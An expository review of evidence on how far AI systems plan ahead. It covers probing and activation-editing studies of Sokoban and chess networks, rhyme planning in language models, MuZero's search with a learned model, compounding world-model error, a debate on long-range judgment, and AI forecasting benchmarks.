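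Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probe's only input was the network's activations for a single square, so it could hardly have worked out the routes by itself. Probes trained on the raw board instead did far worse.

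In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that a similar probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the activations. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for a direction to the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer to redirect the agent's own walk, it solved 98.8% of levels by the long route. When they redirected a box, the success rate was 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the success rates were 28% and 4%, respectively.

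Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on ordinary difficult levels, where a forced move can easily make the puzzle unsolvable. Their edits changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time on average. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate was 82.5%. The average is lower partly because edits tended to fail when they would have trapped a box immediately.

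Bush and colleagues also tracked how the plan formed by holding the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the arrows predicted the agent's later behavior more and more accurately. The network extended several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as its plans became readable.

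*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced this growth to particular weights. Of the network's 96 channels (each a grid with one number per square), 59 hold planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Small blocks of weights copy a planned push from one square to the next, which lengthens the route by one square. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

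This is the closest the evidence comes to showing a repeated planning step inside a network, but the process may not be search in the usual sense. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this conclusion.

### Where the gains from waiting level off

In the 2024 study, six waiting steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Waiting helped mainly by preventing premature pushes. On levels that the network solved only with the wait, when it didn't wait it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the remaining boxes. When it waited, it chose a first push that fit better with the later ones.

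During training, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that most of this pacing gave the network more time to compute. Six forced waiting steps removed about 75% of the early circles, and when the researchers retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty, it used that action in place of many of the circles. The network had therefore already learned to compute for longer before acting, so the forced wait is a smaller departure from training than it seems.

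Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the network's output layer to test larger boards, because the original accepts only a 10 by 10 grid. They trained the network only on the easiest set of levels, called "unfiltered", and allowed it up to 1,000 steps on large levels.

| Levels | Output layer | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered test levels, like those in training | Original | 99.3% |
| Medium difficulty, same size | Original | 76.6% |
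| Levels by other designers, no larger than 10 by 10 | Replaced | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Levels by other designers, one side longer than 10 | Replaced | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Levels by other designers, both sides longer than 10 | Replaced | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The decline with size is hard to interpret because large levels by human designers also tend to be more intricate, and because the replacement output layer agreed with the original one on only 78% of moves on medium levels. Still, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of the levels it trained on.

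On most of these collections, two to four waiting steps helped and more did not. However, one level required 128, and another was solvable with up to 16 but not with 32 or more.

A cleaner test used levels where the agent must push boxes through a long zig-zag corridor. These levels get longer as the board grows, but not much trickier. The network solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it waited.

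The reason may lie in the weights that extend the plan. If each copy from one square to the next kept 90% of the signal, 35% would remain after 10 squares and only 1.5% after 40. More rounds wouldn't help, because the loss comes from distance. The real network is more complicated, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4 in the 2025 study, longer paths became stable and the network solved a 40 by 40 level.

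### Networks with fixed depth

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a feed-forward network on Sokoban in the 2024 study. A probe could predict its box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, so a fixed stack of layers can hold a long plan. But the network computed the plan from scratch at every move, and the plan didn't improve as the agent took more steps. The network solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

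The best-studied example of look-ahead in a feed-forward network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network has 15 layers, keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and picks a move in a single pass. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

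Their main tool was activation patching, which tests whether a network relies on the information in a particular place:

1. Run the network on a chess puzzle.
2. Change the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network prefers a different move, and run it again.
3. Rerun the original puzzle, but overwrite the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
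4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means that the overwritten square held information that the network needed.

Jenner and colleagues counted each player's moves separately, so the third move is the network's own next move after the opponent's reply. Patching the square where that move would land, in layer 10, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. They also compared the other squares, leaving out those directly involved in the first move or the change to the board. Patching the most influential of these reduced the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

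In the chess network Leela, one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. A probe of Leela's internal activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights. These figures come from 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Look-ahead was most likely in these positions, so Leela may use it much less in ordinary play.

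*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Seven moves ahead means four by the network and three by its opponent. The probe's accuracy fell with distance, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also mattered for the fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism. Such reuse could in principle support longer look-ahead, but Leela cannot run its layers again.

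Cruz also studied positions with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which is what we would expect if the network considers both lines. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A network may look ahead correctly and still play a move other than the one it found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations through Leela's output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move, but the final layer replaced it. Most of these winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

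The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching its landing square still had an unusually large effect. Sandmann and colleagues traced the error to a learned bias toward safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. When they edited the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

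Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training targets. The search put 93% of its weight on the correct move, so a poorly chosen training objective doesn't explain the error. The preference for safety presumably helped the network in ordinary games, where sacrifices are rarely right. A shop agent might similarly represent January's cash shortage correctly and still place the September order, because buying in bulk was nearly always right in training.

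### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are harder to study because a plan could concern almost anything, but rhyme gives researchers a target they can check. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found an internal representation of "rabbit", and changing it changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

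Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. A probe can't establish either condition, because it shows only that a later word can be predicted from the model's internal state. For example, a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting requires no plan.

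In the simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already have settled on "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying those features corrected many of their failures.

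The evidence of planning was weaker in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line. It wrote most of the second line and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end. When Hanna and Ameisen injected a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to it about 40% of the time. The words in between also changed, but they led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models therefore planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward from the rhyme.

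*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports that steering them towards another rhyme alters both forward and backward planning. The papers may disagree partly because their standards differ. Hanna and Ameisen saw the intermediate words change too, but they also asked whether the new words helped.

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that such planning grows with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares how well probes predict the rhyme from the line break and from the first position after it. A large gap suggests that the model gathers information about the rhyme before it starts the line. In the Gemma-3 family, the gap grows from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model shows a clear gap. These probe results show that the model contains the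 information, but not that it uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because pretraining puts little pressure on models to learn it. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. A model trained with reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

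### Which results go beyond the trained range

The rhyme results show look-ahead within the trained range, since a line of verse is far shorter than the texts used in pretraining. The model predicts one token at a time, but it computes later predictions partly from its internal states at earlier positions, so training also shapes those states to be useful for later words.

Leela's seven-move lookahead is also within the range its training covered. Its developers trained the network to match the results of a tree search and to predict the outcomes of whole games, so its training already included information about distant moves.

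The DRC comes closer to passing the three-part test, which requires a known training horizon, a test beyond it and an isolated cause. Its training horizon is known to be 120 steps, but a 50-step plan is well within that. The waiting experiment isolates the cause unusually well because it changes only the number of rounds, not the network or the levels. However, it increases the network's computing time rather than the distance it has to plan, and the medium levels are harder than the training levels but no larger.

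The larger boards do exceed the training sizes, but the replaced output layer makes it hard to tell what caused the failures. The 40 by 40 level is the strongest candidate for passing all three parts, but it is only one level, and the network solved it only after researchers found and strengthened the weights that extend its plans. The planning procedure could therefore run much further than training required, but the trained network needed that change to run it that far.

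## Searching with a learned model of the environment

The Sokoban and chess networks developed look-ahead on their own, but engineers can also build it in by writing a search program that calls a learned model repeatedly and compares the predicted futures. The program can call the model 5 or 500 times in a row, however long the rollouts were in training.

Researchers often call a learned model of an environment a world model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes it as an internal simulator that an agent can reuse for a new task by changing only the goal or the reward. (Language models can play this role too, by predicting outcomes in words.) *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) sets out the planning loop that most recent world models share:

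1. Turn the current observation into a latent state, a compact list of numbers.
2. Propose many candidate sequences of actions.
3. Predict where each sequence leads, feeding every predicted state back in as the next input.
4. Pick the sequence with the best predicted result, carry out its first action or first few, observe what happened and start again.

Engineers call this model predictive control. Starting again from a fresh observation keeps old forecasting errors from accumulating as the agent works, but it doesn't help with a decision that has to be right the first time. The shop agent has to chain about 120 one-day forecasts to judge how a bulk order in September will affect cash in January.

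### How prediction errors grow

A short calculation gives the usual bound on the damage. Suppose that one step of prediction is off by at most ε, whatever state it starts from. Suppose also that the environment multiplies the difference between two states by at most L at each step, where L is the sensitivity. If the prediction is off by e(H) after H steps, the next step stretches that error by up to L and adds a new error of up to ε:

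e(H+1) ≤ L × e(H) + ε.

The first state comes from a real observation, so e(0) is zero, and adding up the steps gives

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the bound is simply εH.

If ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is about 0.06 after 5 steps and 11.6 after 50. The second bound is uninformative if the quantities range from 0 to 1. With the same ε and L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however many steps the model predicts.

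The sensitivity L also determines how many more steps the agent can plan with a better predictor. Suppose the agent can tolerate an error of 1. With L at 1.1 and ε at 0.01, the bound allows 25 steps, and making the predictor ten times as accurate raises the limit only to 48. With L at 1, the same improvement raises it from 100 steps to 1,000.

Some prediction errors can fade while others grow, even within the same business. If the shop agent's model overestimates Monday's stock by one crate, it will predict that the next order is one crate smaller, and the error fades. If it wrongly predicts an empty shelf, it will then predict that customers go elsewhere, sales fall and the next order shrinks, so the error grows.

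The bound describes the worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but its first assumption is easy to violate. Researchers usually measure one-step error on real states, while a rollout feeds the network predicted states that may be unlike anything in its training data, where ε could be much larger. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same drift in video generation. Its remedies include predicting compact states instead of pixels and periodically correcting the forecast with real observations. The paper argues that keeping errors bounded over the span a planner needs matters more than achieving a low one-step error.

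A planner may also get by with inaccurate states, since it only has to rank its options correctly.

### How MuZero plans

MuZero is a game-playing system built around this last idea. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed it at DeepMind as a successor to AlphaZero, which searched with a program that contained the exact rules of each game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules, and it does so with three functions:

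- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last eight positions in Go, into a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

Training only requires that the rewards, policies and values computed from the hidden state are accurate, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain a picture of the board.

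MuZero chooses a move with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one node at a time. Each addition is called a simulation and has three stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the search goes down the tree. At each node it follows the move with the highest score Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of moves the search has tried from that node in total, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a constant of about 1.25 that grows very slowly.
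2. **Expansion.** When the search reaches a move it hasn't tried, it calls the dynamics function once to get the new hidden state and the prediction function once to get that state's policy and value.
3. **Backup.** The new value updates the averages for every move on the path back to the current position.

MuZero's search first tries the moves that the policy favours and returns more often to moves that turn out well, so the tree grows deepest along promising lines. MuZero then picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

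To train the three functions, the software draws a position from a stored game and runs the dynamics function for five steps, using the moves the players made. At each step, training pushes the predicted policy towards the move probabilities that the search produced for the corresponding position in the stored game, and the predicted value towards a value target. In board games, the value target is the final result of the game. In Atari video games, it is the reward over the next ten steps plus a bootstrapped value estimate.

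### Searching for longer than in training

In training, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the finished Go system up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long. Over that whole range, it kept up with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules.

A supplementary figure in their paper plots the depth of these searches against a line marking the five trained steps. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) gives numerical depths for smaller versions of MuZero, also trained on five steps. In 9-by-9 Go and in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, the tree was about 15 moves deep on average with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000. So the search ran the dynamics function for three to six times as many steps as its training covered. Doubling the depth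 took at least 25 times as many simulations, because most of the extra ones widened the tree.

Only the learned dynamics were used further ahead than in training. The planning horizon of the whole system did not grow in the same way. The value targets in board games were final results, so every value in the tree was already a prediction about the end of the game, perhaps 200 moves away. The evidence for the dynamics alone comes close to passing the three-part test, because the comparison with AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, nearly isolates the effect of the learned model. AlphaZero's network was also slightly larger.

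The dynamics function may have held up partly because its five-step training sequences could start from any position, so they covered every stage of the game. The rules of Go also don't change between move 10 and move 200. However, nothing in the training forces a hidden state after 15 imagined moves to resemble the one the representation function would compute from the real board.

Guei and colleagues checked this by training an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In both board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurry by the twentieth. In Atari games, they became inaccurate sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

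Larger searches still improved play in the two board games, and Guei and colleagues attribute this to averaging. The search ranks moves by the average of many values. If the errors in those values are independent and have a typical size σ, the average of n values has an error of about σ/√n. In Go, averages over 15 imagined steps were much closer to the truth than single values. But averaging can't remove an error that all the values share. In Pong it made no difference, apparently because the values were consistently too high or consistently too low.

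Across the three studies that tested larger searches, the results depend heavily on the game:

| Study | Game | Simulations per move in training | Effect of larger searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Better up to about 100 times the training search time |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games, average | 50 | Slightly better up to about 100 simulations, then level or slightly worse |
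| Guei and colleagues | 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku | 16 | Better |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | 18 | No change, as play was already near perfect |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pacman | 18 | Worse after thousands of simulations |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Sokoban | 25 | Slightly better up to 625 simulations |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 50 | Slightly better up to 625 simulations |
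| Hamrick and colleagues | Minipacman | 10 | Worse |

The last three rows come from Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues' *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). At 625 simulations, the median score across their tasks was 4.7 percentage points below the score with the training budget. They suggest compounding model error as a possible cause.

They also replaced the learned model with the real simulator. This raised the median score by only about 2 points, so model error can't be the main limit on these agents. The score did more than double in Ms. Pacman, but there the agent also got hidden information from the simulator, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

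Search seems to add little when the trained agent acts, because training on the results of earlier searches has already put most of the benefit into the policy. Hamrick and colleagues scored agents on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%. With no search after training, a version that had looked only one step ahead during training reached 47%, and a version that had searched fully during training reached 90%.

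More search can lower an agent's scores when it meets something new. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on up to 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Model error therefore explains the early drop, but the later drop must come from the policy and the value estimates.

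### Where the learned model can be trusted

Hamrick and colleagues found a more severe failure when they switched to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, including those the policy would almost never choose. Performance collapsed even when the agent had the real simulator. The value estimates were evidently poor for situations the agent had rarely encountered, and a search that picks the highest estimate will pick some of the worst overestimates.

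The learned model has the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero agents trained on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. It compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. Even for the agent's own behaviour, and within the five or ten steps used in training, the error grew with the number of steps. Across all possible sequences of four or eight actions, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

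In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. Searching deeper in a model doesn't help find a better strategy if the model predicts that the strategy will fail.

He and colleagues next ran the search without guidance from the policy, and it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the policy's guidance, search improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than search with the real simulator did, and it never beat the policy in Breakout. This test is harsher than normal use because they replaced the value estimates with long random rollouts inside the model. In the spacecraft task, these rollouts ran for up to 128 steps, while training had covered 10.

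MuZero's policy therefore saves search time by pointing to good moves, and it keeps the search among actions for which the model had data. This makes plans unlike anything the agent has done the hardest to find. If the shop agent's records contain no closing-down sale, for example, its model may be excellent at comparing two ordinary weeks but useless for deciding whether to close one of its shops.

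### Why a planner finds its model's errors

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to favor plans whose outcomes its model overestimates.

Suppose the shop agent compares 1,000 stock plans that would all earn $5,000. Its forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of $300. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest forecast will be about $5,970. With only 10 plans, it would be about $5,460. Searching through more plans therefore makes the agent overestimate its chosen plan by more, without increasing what the shop earns.

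Here the mistake is harmless because all the plans are equally good. More generally, *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. Call this gap Δ. The chosen plan's true cost is at most Δ above its predicted cost, which is no higher than the predicted cost of the truly best plan, which is in turn at most Δ above that plan's true cost. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2Δ worse than the best one available.

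The average error can be small while Δ is large. If the agent's forecasts are exactly right for 999 plans and $10,000 too high for one, the average error is $10, but the agent will almost certainly choose that one plan. Training a model to lower its average error on recorded data may therefore do little to keep a planner from choosing plans the model overestimates.

Looking further ahead makes this worse because each forecast becomes less accurate, as the bound on compounding error suggests, and because there are many more forecasts to choose from. With four possible orders a day, the agent has 1,024 sequences to consider over 5 days and about 10^18 over 30. It can't examine them all, but any method that is good at finding high forecasts will also be good at finding errors that make forecasts too high. Restricting the search to familiar actions, as MuZero's policy does, helps because it removes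 many of the plans with the largest gaps between forecast and actual result.

### World models for robots and Minecraft

Since MuZero, researchers have trained much larger world models on video. Their published results mostly involve short plans.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for a robot arm that predicts a compact description of the next video frame from the current one and the arm's movement. The researchers trained it on 62 hours of video, in 4-second clips of 16 frames. Most of the training was on predicting only the next frame. To reduce how much errors accumulated, they added a loss on two-step rollouts, in which the second prediction starts from the first.

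The robot gets a picture of the goal. The planner samples hundreds of candidate movements, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the picture, samples new ones near them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first movement, and the planner starts over. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

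This control is impressive but involves very little foresight. The paper gives a planning horizon for one comparison, in which the planner looked one movement ahead. The pick-and-place task took about 18 movements, and the researchers supplied three pictures to aim at in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final position. Without the first two, the planner would have had to make the arm reach for the object even though reaching would not yet make the view look more like the goal. According to the paper, longer plans are difficult because errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

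Dreamer 4 comes closer to long rollouts. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The model predicts the next video frame from the player's mouse and keyboard actions and the last 192 frames (9.6 seconds). Its longest training sequences had 256 frames (12.8 seconds). To compare designs, the researchers had models generate videos of 384 frames, 50% longer than the longest training sequences.

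Several design choices target compounding error. The network predicts the clean frame directly, because the usual alternative led to small errors that built up over long videos. When it generates video, the software adds a little noise to the past frames to make the network less sensitive to flaws in its own output. The training sequences are also longer than the network's memory, so it learns to start in the middle of a game. Together with other changes, these choices cut the error score for the generated videos from 306 to 57.

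The researchers calculated that score by cutting each video into 16-frame pieces, each less than a second long, and measuring how closely the pieces resembled real footage. A model could therefore score well and still forget a house once the player had looked away for ten seconds. In a better test, people played inside the model and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a small wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Hafner and colleagues still name short memory as a main weakness, along with inventory items that change over time.

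Dreamer 4 practises inside its world model before it plays, rather than searching during play. Reinforcement learning improves its policy using the imagined results. Hamrick and colleagues call this background planning. Like search, reinforcement learning can exploit flaws in the model, but Hafner and colleagues limit this by penalising the policy for moving far from human play.

Imagined practice raised the share of hour-long games in which the agent made an iron pickaxe from 17% to 29%, and the share in which it found a diamond from zero to 0.7%. People with Minecraft experience need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, but the agent almost certainly doesn't plan that far ahead. The software gave it a fixed list of sub-tasks, from collecting ten logs to mining the diamond, and moved it along the list. Its training also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.997 per frame,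 so a reward one minute away counted for about 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing.

### When prediction is not the obstacle

A planner can do badly on distant goals for reasons other than compounding error. In a simple navigation task described in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner using a small world model called LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Across three saved versions of the model, higher one-step accuracy went with better results on near goals, but the least accurate version did best on distant ones. The paper concludes that the model already contained what the planner needed, but that the planner's measure of success couldn't use it.

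Planners of this kind usually judge a plan by how close its predicted end state is to the goal in the model's latent space. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on recorded data from five environments and found that a smaller distance often did not mean real progress. For example, if a robot has to reach the other side of a wall, standing against the wall can look closer to the goal than walking to the door. Even perfect predictions wouldn't help, because the planner would still choose the wall. The paper's remedy leaves the model unchanged and gives the planner nearer states to aim for.

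*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) treats accumulating errors and misleading distances as separate problems and tries to address both. It adds a second world model that predicts the result of a macro-action, which is a learned group of several ordinary actions. The planner uses the second model to plan in these longer steps and the first to work out the individual actions.

The bound shows when predicting several steps at once helps. With ε at 0.01 and L at 1.1, the bound for 50 single steps was 11.6. Suppose a second model predicts ten steps at once, also with an error of at most 0.01. Earlier errors can still grow by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, over each ten-step prediction, but the model adds a new error only five times instead of 50, so the bound falls to 0.73. Predicting ten steps at once is harder than predicting one, so the error per prediction will probably be larger. The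 ten-step model still has a lower bound as long as that error stays below 0.16, the bound for ten single steps.

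## Better prediction of distant consequences

A model can predict a distant outcome in a single step instead of predicting ten days at a time. Suppose the shop agent has records of 5,000 shops' September stock orders and the cash each shop held the following January. A network trained on these records learns to predict January's cash from the order without predicting the months in between. The agent runs the network once for each possible order and places the one predicted to leave the most cash.

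This network can be trained on existing records, which already contain the outcomes, so nobody has to run a shop for four months. The agent's own practice tasks can stay an hour long while its planning horizon reaches four months, or ten years if the records go back that far. MuZero's value estimates in board games were similar, since each directly forecast the final result.

The bound on compounding error doesn't apply when the agent predicts a distant outcome in one step, without a chain of predictions. That single prediction can still be badly wrong. The records may contain no decisions like the one the agent faces, or the world may have changed since people made the recorded decisions. The agent also needs to know what an order would cause, which can differ from what usually followed such orders in the past.

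### Christiano's argument from next-word prediction

Language models learn from a much broader set of records, which includes a large share of what people have written about how things turned out. Christiano argued in 2022 that this could give a model long-range judgment without long training tasks. The argument, a reply to an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, has roughly four steps:

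1. Language models train on predicting the next word, yet they already know quite a bit about how the world changes over long periods.
2. This knowledge will probably keep improving even if the training tasks get no longer.
3. A model with this knowledge can make reasonable judgments about which actions lead to which distant effects.
4. Most planning consists of short pieces of thinking about a distant question, so it doesn't require practice on long tasks.

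Christiano concluded that developers could probably fine-tune a capable model quickly to pursue distant goals.

The first step is plausible because a single word can depend on events years apart. Suppose a company history describes a retailer that borrowed heavily to open forty shops just before a recession, and the next chapter begins "Two years later, the company". A model that has learned what tends to happen to such retailers will predict the next word better than one that has learned only grammar. The second step is a projection. Few words depend on this kind of knowledge, so the training signal for it is weak, although there is an enormous amount of text.

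Another participant in the discussion gave a concrete version of the fourth step. Writing a plan that would lead to long-term profit is a short task. A developer could train a model on human-written plans labelled by quality, and the model might reach the level of a human expert. The reward would then depend on a plan's predicted consequences rather than its actual ones. One of the essay's authors called this an interesting middle ground between short-term and long-term systems. But if the people who label the plans misjudge what works over ten years, the model will learn their mistakes.

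Christiano expected AI systems to be worse at complex skills that people can judge only after a long time. He left open how much long practice a system needs to form new concepts or understand a field deeply.

### The case for diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman argue that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. They expect that, as with weather forecasts, errors will grow over longer periods until they level off, when the forecast is no more accurate than some simple rule.

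Suppose the shop's weekly sales fluctuate around an average, and 80% of any week's deviation carries over to the next, on average. If sales are $1,000 above average today, the best forecast is $800 above average for next week, $107 above for ten weeks from now and $12 above for twenty weeks. At twenty weeks, an agent that understands the pattern perfectly makes almost the same forecast as one that knows only the average.

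A reader objected that this describes quantities that return to a stable average, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. Barak replied that a relatively simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is mostly noise.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. They take this as a sign that long-range decisions reward information processing less. Christiano considered this argument the weakest part of the essay, because experience and abilities that the test doesn't measure also matter, and companies don't choose their leaders perfectly. One of the essay's authors agreed that it might be.

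Their objection to long training tasks is stronger. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.7% of 500-step attempts avoid one, so an agent that learns by trial and error will rarely see a success. This problem doesn't affect a network that learns from records, because every record includes an outcome, good or bad.

Scarce data is a more serious problem for learning from records. One commenter told Christiano that there will never be enough data to predict complex real-life systems over long periods. A century of records contains only ten separate decades, and a network learns less from the records of 5,000 shops than from 5,000 independent examples if the shops all went through the same recession.

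The two sides partly agree. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that plans years ahead, but they doubt it would do much better than people using short-term AI tools. Christiano agreed that AI's main advantage will probably be in short, well-defined decisions. Even if Barak and Edelman are right, the shop agent might choose a ten-year lease as well as an experienced manager would. Its planning horizon would then be far longer than its one-hour training tasks.

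### How AI forecasters compare with experts

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast real events. Its organisers compare them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

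According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117 (lower is better). A year later, a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from Cassi AI, which combines several language models with automated searches for recent information. It ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

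The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must compare scores from different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where AI benefits from access to data rather than judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. On market questions, forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price, though a Cassi system and the superforecasters appear to have beaten it.

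A separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus does not rely on the old human baseline, because professionals and AI systems compete in it each season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant.

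The best AI systems therefore forecast about as well as experts, but mostly over short periods. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first ranking reflects only events in those 50 days. The institute's July comparison also gives no separate scores for near and distant questions.

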